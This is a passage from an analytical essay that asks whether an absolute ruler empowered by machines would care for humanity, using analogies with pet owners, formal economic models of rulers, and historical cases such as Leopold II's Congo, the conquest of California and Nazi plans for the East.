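John Norton doubts that any such list of conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that a particular fact about the cases justifies each inference. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains because he saw points of light appear ahead of its advancing sunlit edge, then grow and merge with it, as sunrise on Earth lights mountain peaks before the plains. The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and he could have used a face turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first. His inference depended on the dark patches being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and it was as good as his reasons for believing that. Similarly, engineers who use the friction of a fluid in a pipe to predict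 how fast it loses heat measure both instead of judging how alike friction and heat are. They find that the analogy works roughly for turbulent gases and fails for liquids.

Bartha (2020) accepts that there is no universal rule for analogical inference but still sees a use for general criteria alongside the facts. In *Material Theory Responses*, Norton agrees with nearly all of Bartha's appraisal. For a world ruler, both approaches lead us to examine the link between power and conduct in the known case. Bartha would have us state that link, and Norton would have us investigate whether it exists.

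### Pets and livestock

Herd cites powerful people's usual care for their children and pets as a sign of decent character. Pets make the better comparison, because evolution has given parents strong feelings for their own children, which limits what we can infer about how they would treat strangers. A dog's owner has about as much power as ordinary people ever hold over another creature. Owners can confine a dog, sell it or pay a vet to kill it, but many instead spend a good deal of money keeping it healthy.

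| | Owner and pet | Ruler and humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The owner holds nearly all the power | The ruler holds all of it |
| | The owner seldom needs the animal's labour | The ruler needs nobody's labour |
| | Care takes a small part of the owner's income | Care takes a far smaller part of the ruler's wealth |
| Negative analogy | The owner chose the animal and lives with it | The ruler did not choose eight billion people and will never meet most of them |
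| | The animal can't criticise its owner or reject his beliefs | People can do both |
| | The law forbids some cruelty | Nobody can punish the ruler |
| Neutral analogy | The owner grows attached to the animal | Unknown |

The table leaves out the prior association, which Herd's argument depends on. Unchallenged power can't explain why owners are kind, because it also goes with slaughter. Owners hold just as much power over pigs and chickens, through the farmers they pay, and they have tens of billions of land animals killed for food every year, many after a life in crowded sheds. This counts against the suggestion that people with secure power over the helpless have no reason to be anything but kind.

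Herd could answer that people kill pigs for meat, and that a ruler would want nothing comparable from human bodies. For that reason, livestock don't support claim C, that an absolute ruler would probably destroy or replace most people. But meat is a modest pleasure, and many people who could easily afford to eat something else go on eating it. Their behaviour counts against the idea that people reliably become generous when generosity requires almost no sacrifice. People must also care somewhat about the creature that would benefit.

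Attachment better explains why people treat dogs well and pigs badly. An owner names his dog, sees it every day and gets affection in return, but he encounters pigs only as meat. If attachment is the cause, then, like a craving for admiration, it could protect a ruler's court but would do little for everyone else. Wild animals today are in much the same position as the people outside that court. Hardly anyone hates orangutans, but people have cleared a great deal of their forest to grow oil palms.

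Even loving owners neuter their pets and decide when they go outside. Shelters put down healthy animals that nobody wants. Breeders have turned wolves into pugs, some of which struggle to breathe, because people like flat faces. cousin_it fears that a ruler might similarly prefer new creatures of his own design. If we completely accepted the analogy between rulers and pet owners, it would still give us reason to expect only that the ruler would keep some people comfortable, not that he would leave them free, let them have children as they pleased or keep eight billion of them.

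Some differences between people and pets favour Herd. People can describe their suffering and ask for it to stop, and most of us care more about a human stranger than about a pig. Other differences count against him. Rulers have killed a great many people over their religion or their relatives' politics, and owners have no such reasons to harm a pet. We therefore can't infer from how owners treat pets how often an absolute ruler would kill for these reasons.

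Part of the argument still holds. An owner who pays for an operation on an old, blind dog, when an injection would be far cheaper, is not protecting a worker or avoiding a revolt. Company is also a weak explanation when the dog is too ill to provide much of it. So something besides need and fear can restrain people who hold nearly total power. But the same people don't show that restraint toward similar animals they have never met, so we can't tell how many human beings a ruler would care about. The analogy makes a kind ruler a serious possibility, but it can't support a figure like Herd's 90–99%.

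### Combining several imperfect classes

Because every available class lacks something important, a forecaster will want to use more than one. A few rules make this less arbitrary.

1. Fix the outcome first. Extinction, the killing of most people and comfortable captivity are different predictions, and a class that bears on one may have no bearing on another.

2. State the cause at work in each class and ask whether the ruler would share it. Slaveholders kept people alive partly because they could sell them, so their restraint in this respect has little bearing on a ruler with no use for money.

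3. Assign each class to the part of the question it fits, instead of averaging them all. Suppose that settler governments suggest a 50% chance of mass killing when people are in the way of something the ruler wants, and that pet owners suggest 2% when they are not. (These figures are invented too.) If *w* is the chance that people are in the way, the total is 0.5*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*). With *w* at 0.2 this comes to 11.6%, and with *w* at 0.6 it comes to 30.8%. A plain average of the two classes gives 26%, which is the answer for *w* = 0.5, so a forecaster who averages has assumed a value for *w* without defending it. If he then adds another class with a rate of 50%, his average rises to 34%, although he may have learned nothing new about what the ruler would want.

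4. Do not count the same evidence twice. Several analogies that point the same way are normally stronger than one. But founders of empires, dictators and slaveholders all needed other people's work and feared revolt, and if all three groups were brutal, this shared situation may be the reason. A fourth group in the same situation would add little. A group that was secure and needed nobody would add much more, even if it was small.

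5. Let an opponent choose a class. If the estimate moves from 5% to 40% when settler governments replace pet owners, the forecaster should report both figures and say which difference between the classes produces the gap. Here it would be whether people occupy something the ruler wants, and further research could reduce the disagreement by finding out what people still want once they have almost everything.

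## Formal models of a ruler who no longer needs his subjects

Economists and political scientists have modelled how a selfish ruler would treat his subjects. They built these models to explain ordinary governments, whose rulers all depend on other people. But in each model we can set that dependence to zero and work out which of the ruler's reasons for helping or harming people remain.

### The bandit who settles down

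In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China and taxed its people heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why. Where roving bandits compete to steal, nobody has much reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit", who keeps other thieves out and lives off regular taxes, collects more in the long run if he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because it reduces the number of people he can tax.

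The model assumes that the ruler cares only about his own revenue and expects to stay in power. Suppose he takes a share *t* of everything his subjects produce, and that spending *g* on public goods, such as canals and police, raises total output to *Y*(*g*). He is left with

*tY*(*g*) − *g*

The ruler's tax revenue minus his spending is largest when the last unit he spends raises output by 1/*t*, where *t* is the tax rate, because he then gets exactly one unit back in tax. At *t* = 0.5, the last unit must raise output by 2. He will build a canal that costs one million and adds three million to the harvest, because he gets half of the three million. He won't build one that costs the same but adds only a million and a half, although his subjects would be better off with it.

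The same fraction limits how much he takes. If the tax rate that brings in the most revenue is one-third, the last dollar he collects shrinks the national income by three dollars. One of those three would have been his, so he breaks even and stops. A democratic majority that collected the same tax and also earned a third of the national income from its own work would lose two dollars for that last dollar of tax, so it would stop at a lower rate. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority with a large enough share of earned income would take nothing from everyone else. Rulers in these models treat people better when more of their own income depends on everyone's prosperity.

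If the ruler also has machines that produce an amount *M*, all of which he keeps, he is left with *M* + *tY*(*g*) − *g*. The best *g* doesn't depend on *M*, so wealth alone doesn't remove his reason to build the canal. He loses that reason only when he no longer wants what his subjects produce, or when his machines make better use of the same land and water.

To see how quickly the motive fades, suppose the subjects' output is 2*p*√*g*, where *p* is their productivity. (The curve is invented, but it has diminishing returns, as most real investments do.) The ruler then spends (*tp*)² on them. With *t* at 0.5, he spends 25 when *p* is 10, 0.25 when *p* is 1, and nothing when *p* is 0. In this example a tenfold fall in productivity cuts his spending a hundredfold, so subjects could lose most of their protection well before they became useless.

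In a model based on Olson's argument, a ruler's security in power protects people only while they are the best available users of what they own. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to fall within the year will seize any asset worth more than the tax it yields in that year. Suppose an orchard is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last five years would collect 40, so he takes the orchard, while one who expects to last fifty would collect 400, so he leaves it with its owner. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to wish their king a long life. But if the ruler's machines could earn him 20 a year from the same orchard, he would take it however long he expected to reign.

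Olson's model of the stationary bandit implies that a ruler would stop providing for people whose work was worth nothing to him, but it doesn't predict what else he would do with them, because it includes only his income from them. Olson compares the bandit to a rancher who makes sure that his cattle are safe and have water. If the rancher lost all interest in beef and couldn't sell it, he would stop supplying the water. He might then turn the cattle loose, keep a few he was fond of, or shoot them because he wanted the pasture for something else.

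Olson's one case of people who yield no surplus is also inconclusive. He says that bands of hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Being unprofitable protected people from slavery, but it also meant that captors had no economic reason to keep anyone they had already taken.

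In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that real dictators fit the model. Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, or something more idiosyncratic, rather than revenue. He adds that a stationary bandit may resist reform more fiercely because he has so much to lose and fears that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

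The two objections apply differently to an absolute ruler. Nobody could overthrow him, so he would have no reason to keep people poor for his own safety. But if some dictators want power for its own sake, their desire to dominate people could outlast any need for them. We can't infer from Olson's model what such a ruler would do, even if the model describes many ordinary kings quite well.

### Paying the people who keep him in office

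In the 2000s the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed *selectorate theory*, which explains how rulers treat people in terms of whose support they need. The *selectorate*, of size *S*, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, of size *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. This coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few dozen generals in a military dictatorship. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and that they do so by giving their coalition more than a challenger could credibly promise.

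A leader can reward his supporters with private goods, such as cash and mansions, that go only to them, or with public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone. Suppose he has a budget of one million, and that spending it all on clean water would be worth 5 to each person in the country. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them 10,000 instead, so they prefer the cash and everyone else drinks dirty water. If he needs 500,000 supporters, the cash comes to only 2 each, so they prefer the water. With a budget *B* and a public good worth *b* to each person, he switches from cash to public goods when

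*W* > *B*/*b*

which here means 200,000 supporters. People outside the coalition get clean water only because he can't supply it to his supporters alone.

The ratio *W*/*S* also matters. A supporter who deserts to a challenger can't be sure of a place in the next coalition, and if the challenger picks from the whole selectorate, the chance is roughly *W*/*S*. When a dictator needs 100 people out of a possible million, a deserter has about one chance in 10,000. Supporters will therefore stay loyal for relatively little money, and the leader can keep more for himself.

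This fits cousin_it's observation that subjects usually fare worse under less accountable rulers, and his example of Leopold II, who had to satisfy many Belgians but hardly any Congolese. But the trend shouldn't be extended to a coalition of zero, because a dictator with a small coalition takes from the population partly to pay his supporters. If machines guard the palace, he has no supporters to pay and so one less reason to take from everyone else, but he has also lost his last political reason to supply clean water. He can spend the whole budget as he likes. The theory explains a ruler's conduct by his need to stay in office, so it doesn't predict what he would do with money he doesn't need for that purpose.

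### When killing pays

Neither theory gives a ruler a positive reason to kill unproductive people. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model the decision to kill directly. They predict that mass killing is most likely where a country earns a great deal from natural resources, its population is polarised, institutions constrain how groups share the resource income, and labour is unproductive. The last two conditions matter because a group in power may have to share resource income with a rival group. If it kills members of the rival group, it can keep more of the income but loses the value of their work.

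A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how these conditions interact. Let *v* be the resource income that the rulers must give up to one member of the rival group, *y* what they gain from his work, and *k* the cost of killing him, including the risk of retaliation. On purely selfish grounds, killing pays when

*v* > *y* + *k*

If *v* is 50, *y* is 40 and *k* is 20, a selfish ruler lets a subject live, because killing him would gain 50 and lose 60. If the subject's work becomes almost worthless and *y* falls to 5, killing him still gains 50 but loses only 25. This is the pessimists' argument in its clearest form, because only the subject's usefulness has changed, not his claim on the oil money.

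Under absolute power, however, all three numbers change. The ruler needs nobody's work, so *y* is zero. No institution or army can make him share, so *v* is also zero unless people occupy something he wants. His machines let him kill with very little effort, but *k* is probably still slightly above zero, because any massacre takes some resources and attention. Killing therefore leaves him slightly worse off when *v* is zero, but better off if *v* is even slightly above *k*.

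A ruler could also cause mass death without ordering any killing. If his machines took over all the farmland and he shared nothing, people would starve. For *v* to be effectively zero, he must leave them enough land or food to live on and not mind doing so.

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions with data on countries and on ethnic groups within them. They report that the results confirm the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds, and of the other main conditions in the model. This is evidence that greed, and not only hatred, contributes to mass killing, and that useful labour protects people to some extent.

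But the rulers in such data were rarely secure. Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, surveys the statistical research and notes that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil wars. Most of the killers therefore had armed enemies, and many could expect to lose the oil fields or their lives if they lost. We can't use their behaviour to estimate how often a ruler would kill people who had no army and no claim on his income. The finding about resources is more relevant, because an absolute ruler might still want the land under a city.

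In these models, therefore, the ruler has no instrumental reason to be either cruel or kind. How he treats his subjects depends only on his preferences, and optimists argue that even weak goodwill would be enough for him to treat them well.

### Why a rich ruler might be generous

Seth Herd thinks that generosity would cost an absolute ruler almost nothing. To state this exactly, suppose the ruler has resources *R*, spends *x* on other people and keeps the rest. His satisfaction is

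ln(*R* − *x*) + *a* · ln(*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is how much he cares about other people's comfort compared with his own projects. At the best *x*, moving one more unit from himself to others would cost him as much as it gained him, so 1/(*R* − *x*) = *a*/*x*. Solving this gives

*x* = *aR*/(1 + *a*)

If *a* is 0.01, he cares about everyone else combined one-hundredth as much as he cares about his own projects, and he gives away about 1% of what he has. If *R* were a million times the world's current annual output, he would give away about 9,900 times that output.

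Under the formula, a ruler gives away the same share however rich he is. A medieval king with the same *a* would give about 1%, which might come to a few loaves of bread per family. This supports Herd's reading of history, since a ruler who looked heartless when he was poor might have had the same slight goodwill that would make people rich once a ruler had far more to give.

Because ln(*x*) falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, using a logarithm guarantees that a ruler with any goodwill would give people something. We can remove this assumption by supposing that people already have an amount *s* of their own, which changes the last term to *a* · ln(*x* + *s*). The gift becomes (*aR* − *s*)/(1 + *a*), and he gives nothing until *R* exceeds *s*/*a*. With *a* at 0.01, he must have more than a hundred times as much as everyone else together before he gives anything. A ruler with the resources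 of many planets would easily have that much, so Herd's argument still holds, provided he lets people keep *s*.

The sceptic in the discussion of Davidson argued that wants never run out. Two hundred years ago, people would have laughed at anyone who called air conditioning a basic need, and a billionaire may feel that he needs staff to clean his mansion. The sceptic added that most people in rich countries already have more than enough for their physical needs but seldom share much with strangers.

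The formula already assumes that the ruler always wants more, so growing wants do not refute it. The low level of sharing is a better objection, because it suggests that *a* may be very small. Herd concedes that people give little to strangers but says that few give exactly nothing. If *a* were one in a million, the ruler in the example would still give people about as much as the whole world produces now. This result is the great strength of the argument, but it depends as much on the shape of the logarithm as on the size of *R*.

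### Where the argument fails

**His own projects may have constant returns.** The logarithm implies that doubling an already enormous fortune adds little that the ruler cares about. That is true of food and beds, but Olson points out that a ruler wants more than he can eat or wear, and that the greatest costs of autocrats come from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who wanted as many copies of himself as possible might value the billionth copy as much as the first. His satisfaction would then be (*R* − *x*) + *a* · ln(*x*), and the best gift is *x* = *a*, however rich he becomes.

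The table compares three kinds of ruler, each with *a* = 0.01. The middle one values his own projects at twice the square root of what he spends on them, so his returns diminish more slowly than they would under a logarithmic function.

| Value of his own projects | Gift when *R* = 100 | Gift when *R* = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | about 1 | about 990,000 |
| Square root | about 0.1 | about 100 |
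| Constant returns | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When wealth grows a millionfold, the first gift grows about a millionfold, the second grows about a thousandfold, and the third stays about the same. All three rulers always want more, but people share in the abundance only if the satisfaction a ruler gets from extra spending on himself falls quickly enough as that spending rises. (The weights in different rows aren't strictly comparable, because the meaning of *a* depends on the scale of the other term, but this doesn't affect how each gift grows.) If a ruler values both spending on himself and spending on others at a constant rate, so that his satisfaction is (*R* − *x*) + *ax*, he gives nothing whenever *a* is below 1.

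Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. This is a good reply to a ruler who wants pleasure, since there are only so many hours in a day, but it doesn't help against one who wants to fill the galaxies with monuments he will never visit. Herd doubts that a ruler would choose such an unimaginative future and never change his mind, though he himself calls this reasoning weak.

**The weight *a* may be zero or negative.** If it is zero, the ruler gives people nothing and gains slightly by taking what they have. If he enjoys their suffering, abundance likewise lets him be cruel with little sacrifice. Let *h* be what he spends on tormenting people and *m* how much he values it. Maximising ln(*R* − *h*) + *m* · ln(*h*) gives *h* = *mR*/(1 + *m*), so with *m* at 0.01 he spends about 1% of a vast fortune on torment.

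A ruler can wish most people well and still hate a minority. If he gives each group its own weight, every group with a positive weight becomes rich, and a group that he hates gets nothing or worse. Herd expects good results from anyone who wishes people even slightly more good than harm, but subtracting a ruler's total ill will from his total goodwill hides how he would treat the group he hates.

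**He may want fewer people.** The formula fixes the total gift but not how many people share it. If the ruler cares about the comfort of the average person, the last term becomes *a* · ln(*x*/*n*) for a population of *n*. Halving the population then pleases him as much as doubling the gift, and he may prefer killing if it takes fewer resources. To rule this out, we have to assume that he cares about particular people, wants many people to exist, or objects to killing. Most people object to killing, but the ruler's wealth doesn't imply that he does.

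**He may prefer new beings to existing people.** The same formula applies to cousin_it's worry about creatures of the ruler's own design. Suppose the ruler can spend *y* on beings designed to please him, and that each unit spent on them satisfies his generous impulses *b* times as well as a unit spent on existing people. The last term becomes *a* · ln(*x* + *by*). If *b* is even slightly above 1, he still gives away 1%, but all of it goes to the new beings and none to existing people.

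He would behave differently if his utility function had a separate term for each group. Each would get a share, just as a parent who has a second child doesn't usually stop feeding the first. So the treatment of existing people depends largely on whether he sees them as replaceable. We love particular people and would not exchange them for more pleasant ones, but a ruler would feel this attachment to only a tiny fraction of humanity. To see the rest as irreplaceable, he would need something more like a principle that people matter whether or not they please him.

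### What Herd and cousin_it still dispute

Herd and cousin_it disagree less about *a* than their forecasts suggest. Herd says that without the enormous wealth he expects from advanced AI, he would agree that leaders take most of what there is and leave little for everyone else. With that wealth, he thinks even the small share left over would be enormous.

cousin_it replies that competition prevents such plenty, because it can burn any amount of resources, and whoever refuses to burn them gets taken over. Suppose two rulers can each grow their wealth at the same rate, but one gives away 1% of it every year. After a century he has about 37% as much as his rival, and after five centuries less than 1%. Herd expects the period of intense competition to be fairly short, since nobody can go on building weapons forever without using them. In any case the argument concerns rival rulers, and cousin_it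 accepts that there might be plenty under a single powerful and benevolent one.

cousin_it also says that rich societies wouldn't have so much easily preventable homelessness if people were good enough by nature, and that history sets an upper limit on how good we can assume them to be. Homelessness does suggest that many people give little weight to strangers. But history sets an upper limit only if rulers' circumstances never made them behave worse than they wished, which is exactly what Herd denies. Homelessness is also an imperfect test, because no single person can end it with one order, and voters who would like to end it disagree about how.

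Even a ruler who starts with some goodwill may not keep it. One commenter took Herd to be imagining a ruler who has a small chance each day of asking his AI system to make everyone's life better. If that chance is one in 10,000, the probability that he asks within a century is about 97%. But the commenter pointed out that he might first make some other request that changes his mind or character so that he never asks. If the daily chance of that is three in 10,000, the probability that he makes the good request first is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, however long he lives. Herd's forecast doesn't need the ruler's values to improve, but it does require that they not get worse before he acts on them. Making him richer or more secure in these models doesn't guarantee that.

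## Historical cases in which constraints differed

In the economists' models, a ruler who needs and fears nobody does whatever he prefers, so evidence about what such a ruler would prefer has to come from elsewhere. The most useful historical cases are those in which one constraint weakened while other conditions stayed much the same.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa that he never visited. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both countries at once under different institutions.

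In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament. He twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, and he complained openly that the constitution restricted him. But he backed a large programme of public works in 1886 to relieve unemployment, and an 1889 law that barred children under twelve from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

In the Congo, Leopold needed the cooperation only of the men he hired. His police force, the Force Publique, earned low wages plus commissions and enforced rubber quotas by beating, maiming and killing villagers. Soldiers cut off hands to prove how many rebels they had killed. Many of these "rebels" were villagers who had resisted forced labour, and an American witness saw the hands of small children among those cut off. Leopold spent almost nothing on the population and built roads only where they helped to move rubber.

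Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule of the Congo comes closer to showing his real character than his rule of Belgium does, because he inherited the Belgian constitution but could have given the Congo any institutions he liked. His conduct also fits selectorate theory, under which he treated Belgians well because he needed their support, much as the sceptic of January 2025 would expect.

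The Belgian half of the experiment is less clear than this suggests. At the start of Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and most men did not get the vote until the 1890s, so the law of 1889 mainly helped families who had no say in elections. Workers had rioted across Belgium's industrial districts in 1886, and fear of more riots may explain the reforms better than any need for votes. Leopold may also have cared more about Belgians than about Africans. Even a largely hostile biographer, Barbara Emerson, thought he wanted to relieve misery at home out of "benevolent paternalism".

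To check whether racism explains the contrast, Bueno de Mesquita adds Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the independent Congo in 1965, renamed it Zaire and ruled for 32 years.

| | Leopold in Belgium | Leopold in the Congo | Mobutu in the Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose support he needed | Parliament and its voters | Hired officials and soldiers | The army and a small circle of cronies |
| Main source of wealth | A growing industrial economy | Ivory, then rubber from forced labour | Copper and foreign aid |
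| Same race as his subjects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deaths attributed to him | None on this scale | Millions | Hundreds of thousands |

Mobutu's record shows that a ruler need not be a foreigner or a racist to rob, torture and kill Congolese people. Racism may still have made a difference, since the estimated death toll under Leopold is at least ten times the toll under Mobutu. The two men also ruled the same place, with the same natural wealth, and Mobutu took over a society that Leopold's regime had already damaged. That damage could account for some of the poverty that Bueno de Mesquita blames on Mobutu's small coalition.

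### Forced labour and the men who enforced it

*Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) argues that historians have paid too much attention to Leopold's character. Its account starts with a state that had very little money and too few officials to supervise anyone in the forest. In 1891 the state claimed ownership of all "vacant" land, including most of the forests where rubber grew. It leased large parts of this land to private companies, and villagers had to gather rubber as a tax.

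In one company's territory in the Congo, each man had to deliver four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries, often former slaves, lived in the villages at the inhabitants' expense and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind. If a whole village failed, soldiers might take hostages, burn the crops or massacre people. Officials had copied much of this from slave traders who were already raiding the eastern Congo. Agents received bonuses for higher output, and their superiors in Brussels kept asking for more. The men who cut off people's hands were afraid too. One soldier told a Danish missionary that their superiors killed soldiers who brought no rubber, and that the commissioner had promised a shorter term of service to those who brought plenty of hands.

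Leopold did not need the consent of the Congolese. He depended heavily on their labour, but this did not protect them. Mancur Olson's stationary bandit spares his subjects because he will want to tax them again next year. Leopold's agents behaved more like roving bandits, because they earned bonuses on the current year's rubber and lost nothing when a worker died. In some districts they exhausted both the people and the rubber vines.

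cousin_it cites the contrast between Belgium and the Congo as part of a trend in which people fare worse under less accountable rulers. An absolute ruler would certainly be unaccountable. But the Congolese suffered largely because Leopold wanted something that only their labour could supply, and a ruler whose machines did all the work would not have that motive. Seth Herd likewise attributes the atrocities to the rubber trade.

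Leopold's behaviour as he grew richer fits Herd's argument less well. By about 1900, rubber had turned the Congo's deficits into large surpluses, and Leopold could have afforded proper wages and some supervision of his agents. According to Roes, he kept the administration short of money and reserved substantial sums for imperial projects and his own glory. A decree of November 1903 limited forced labour to forty hours a month, but officials in Brussels made it clear that revenue should keep rising. Leopold was still far poorer than the ruler Herd imagines, and every reform would have meant less rubber. Even so, his wealth grew enormously with no sign that he became more generous to the Congolese. He behaved like the ruler whose desire to spend on his own projects hardly diminishes as he spends more on them.

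Some of the violence in the Congo might have happened without Leopold. The French Congo also handed territory to concession companies, and Roger Casement, the British consul who reported on the atrocities under Leopold, later wrote a similar report about rubber gathering in the Amazon. High rubber prices and weak government may therefore have mattered more than having one man in charge. Roes notes that forced cotton growing in a later period was equally coercive but much less violent, so forced labour alone does not explain the violence either.

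Leopold might also have behaved differently if he had lived among the people his agents were maiming, so we can't attribute the whole contrast between Belgium and the Congo to their institutions. But a ruler of eight billion people would never meet most of his subjects either, so the Congo resembles the case we want to predict in this respect.

Nobody knows how many people died. One group of historians estimates that about half the population perished, and the best-known figure is ten million. Others consider the population data too poor to support any total, and point to epidemics of sleeping sickness and smallpox. Roes accepts that no firm figure is possible, but he objects to treating the epidemics as an independent cause. Forced labour, burned fields and flight left people hungry and exhausted, and the population also fell sharply in places that escaped the main epidemics. As a comparison,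 he cites the Congolese wars after 1996, for which an aid organisation estimated 5.4 million deaths and attributed only 0.4% of them directly to violence. A ruler can therefore cause huge numbers of deaths by destroying people's way of life, whether or not he wants them dead.

According to *The Crime of the Congo* (2023), a Cambridge University Press book chapter, the argument over whether what happened in Leopold's Congo was genocide has continued since the writer Adam Hochschild said in 1998 that, strictly speaking, it was not. Leopold's officials had no general plan to exterminate the Congolese, whose labor they needed. But one district commissioner, Jules Jacques, ordered a subordinate to warn the people of Inongo that Jacques would kill them all if they cut down another rubber vine.

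### Wanted for their land or for their work

The United States seized California from Mexico in 1846, and gold miners arrived in large numbers from 1848. They wanted the land, and most had little use for the people living on it. California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 by the early 1870s. Disease and hunger killed many, but settlers, militias and soldiers also killed thousands. In January 1851 the governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature to expect a war of extermination until "the Indian race becomes extinct". The state paid for militia campaigns, and the federal government later repaid much of the cost.

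During the same years, the number of enslaved people in the American South rose from about 3.2 million in 1850 to nearly 4 million in 1860. White Americans in the South and in California held strongly racist beliefs and lived under the same national government. The clearest difference is that slaveholders owned people whom they could put to work or sell, often for more than a thousand dollars each, whereas a Californian miner gained nothing from a Native person's survival. This is probably the best historical support for the view that usefulness keeps people alive.

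However, an owner's incentive to keep people alive depends on what it costs to replace them. In eighteenth-century Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, sugar planters could buy new captives from slave ships, and they worked people so hard that deaths far outnumbered births. American slaveholders could not legally import captives after 1808, so they had a strong financial reason to want enslaved women to have children. Leopold's agents got their workers for nothing. People were safest where they were expensive to replace. The sceptic of January 2025 feared the opposite condition, in which a ruler can replace anyone with something he likes better.

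California is also hard to interpret. Native Californians had little immunity to the newcomers' diseases. Some settlers did want their labour, and an 1850 state law let settlers bind Native children, and adults arrested as vagrants, to work for them. Fear and revenge also played a part. As miners and ranchers destroyed the Native food supply, hungry Native people took cattle, and settlers responded with massacres.

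The settlement of California offers direct evidence on whether conquerors will leave people enough to live on. In 1851 and 1852 federal commissioners signed eighteen treaties with Native groups that would have reserved roughly 7 or 8% of the state for them. California's politicians objected that the reserved land might contain gold or good farmland, and the US Senate refused to ratify the treaties. The settlers would have kept more than nine-tenths of an exceptionally rich territory and still thought the remainder worth taking. Unlike an absolute ruler, most of them were not yet rich and hoped that more land would make them so. But the argument that a faint goodwill is enough assumes that people who have most of everything will stop wanting the rest, and as a group these settlers did not.

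### Masters and camp guards

Some people have held nearly unlimited power over a few others. For a long time, a Roman master could legally kill his slaves, and a slave too old or ill to work only cost him money. How masters treated such slaves is therefore good evidence of what the masters wanted.

In his farming handbook, written in the second century BC, the Roman statesman Cato the Elder advised owners to sell old or sickly slaves along with worn-out oxen and old tools. Some masters in Rome abandoned sick slaves on an island in the Tiber to avoid the trouble of treating them. According to the biographer Suetonius, the emperor Claudius ruled that slaves abandoned in this way were free, and that a master who killed one instead would be guilty of murder. The ruling suggests that the practice was common enough to bother the emperor. Plutarch, who wrote a biography of Cato more than two centuries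 after Cato's death, was disgusted by Cato's advice. He said he would not sell even an old ox that had worked for him, let alone an old man.

Cato and Plutarch had much the same legal power over the people they owned, but felt very differently about using it. Other Romans freed slaves in large numbers, although some did so for money or in exchange for continued service. Cato's example is worrying because he wished his old slaves no harm. He had no further use for them and wanted to stop paying for their food. A world ruler with the same attitude and unlimited wealth might keep feeding everyone because he would never notice the expense, or he might never give the order to feed them.

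Other people also constrained masters. Neighbours could think badly of them, slaves could run away or murder them, and later emperors restricted what they could do. Guards in the Nazi concentration camps beat and killed prisoners who could do almost nothing to resist, but the guards and even the commandants had superiors. In 1945 the SS, which ran the camps, shot Karl-Otto Koch, a former commandant of Buchenwald, after one of its own courts convicted him of corruption and murder.

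Guards often tormented prisoners when they had nothing to gain by it, and some plainly enjoyed it. But they had joined or been drafted into an organisation that rewarded hardness and taught them that the prisoners were enemies, and they tried to impress one another. We can't tell from their conduct how a person would act with the same power and no comrades to impress. Their conduct does show that safety alone does not make people gentle, because an armed guard had very little to fear from a starving prisoner.

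At Auschwitz, SS doctors sent most of the Jews who arrived straight to the gas chambers, including nearly all the children and old people, and kept some of the others for forced labour. Their usefulness protected them only for a time. The regime went beyond the kind of neglect Cato recommended for those who could not work. It used trains, staff and money to find and murder people across Europe while it was fighting a war. Its leaders claimed that Jews were a deadly threat, and if they believed it, they were acting partly from fear. The fear had no basis, and a lack of honest advice does not explain why they held it. Herd's honest adviser could easily have refuted the belief, but it's hard to imagine Hitler listening.

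### What the Nazis planned to do after winning

Plans for after a victory are unusually informative because the planners can assume that their enemies have already lost. In 1941 and 1942, planners working for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, drew up versions of the *Generalplan Ost*, a scheme for settling Germans across eastern Europe. One version has not survived, but Erhard Wetzel, an official in the ministry for the occupied eastern territories, described it in an April 1942 memorandum.

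The planners counted 45 million people in the region and meant to remove 31 million of them over about thirty years, mostly to western Siberia. They wanted to expel 80–85% of Poles, 75% of Belarusians and 65% of western Ukrainians. The 14 million they intended to keep were people they thought they could turn into Germans and others whose work they wanted. Wetzel noted that the total of 45 million included five or six million Jews, whom the planners expected to be gone before the resettlement began.

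Sending tens of millions of people to Siberia without enough food or shelter would have killed a great many of them. German officials had already accepted deaths on that scale in May 1941, when they planned to feed the army from Soviet farmland. They wrote that tens of millions of people there would become superfluous and would have to die or go to Siberia.

Wetzel did not want Germany to kill the Poles as it was killing the Jews. He argued that doing so would burden Germans with guilt for years and lose them sympathy everywhere, since neighbouring peoples would expect the same treatment when their turn came. He suggested sending some Poles to Brazil. An absolute ruler would have no neighbours to reassure, so the prospect of losing their sympathy would not restrain him. He also would not need labour from any of the 14 million.

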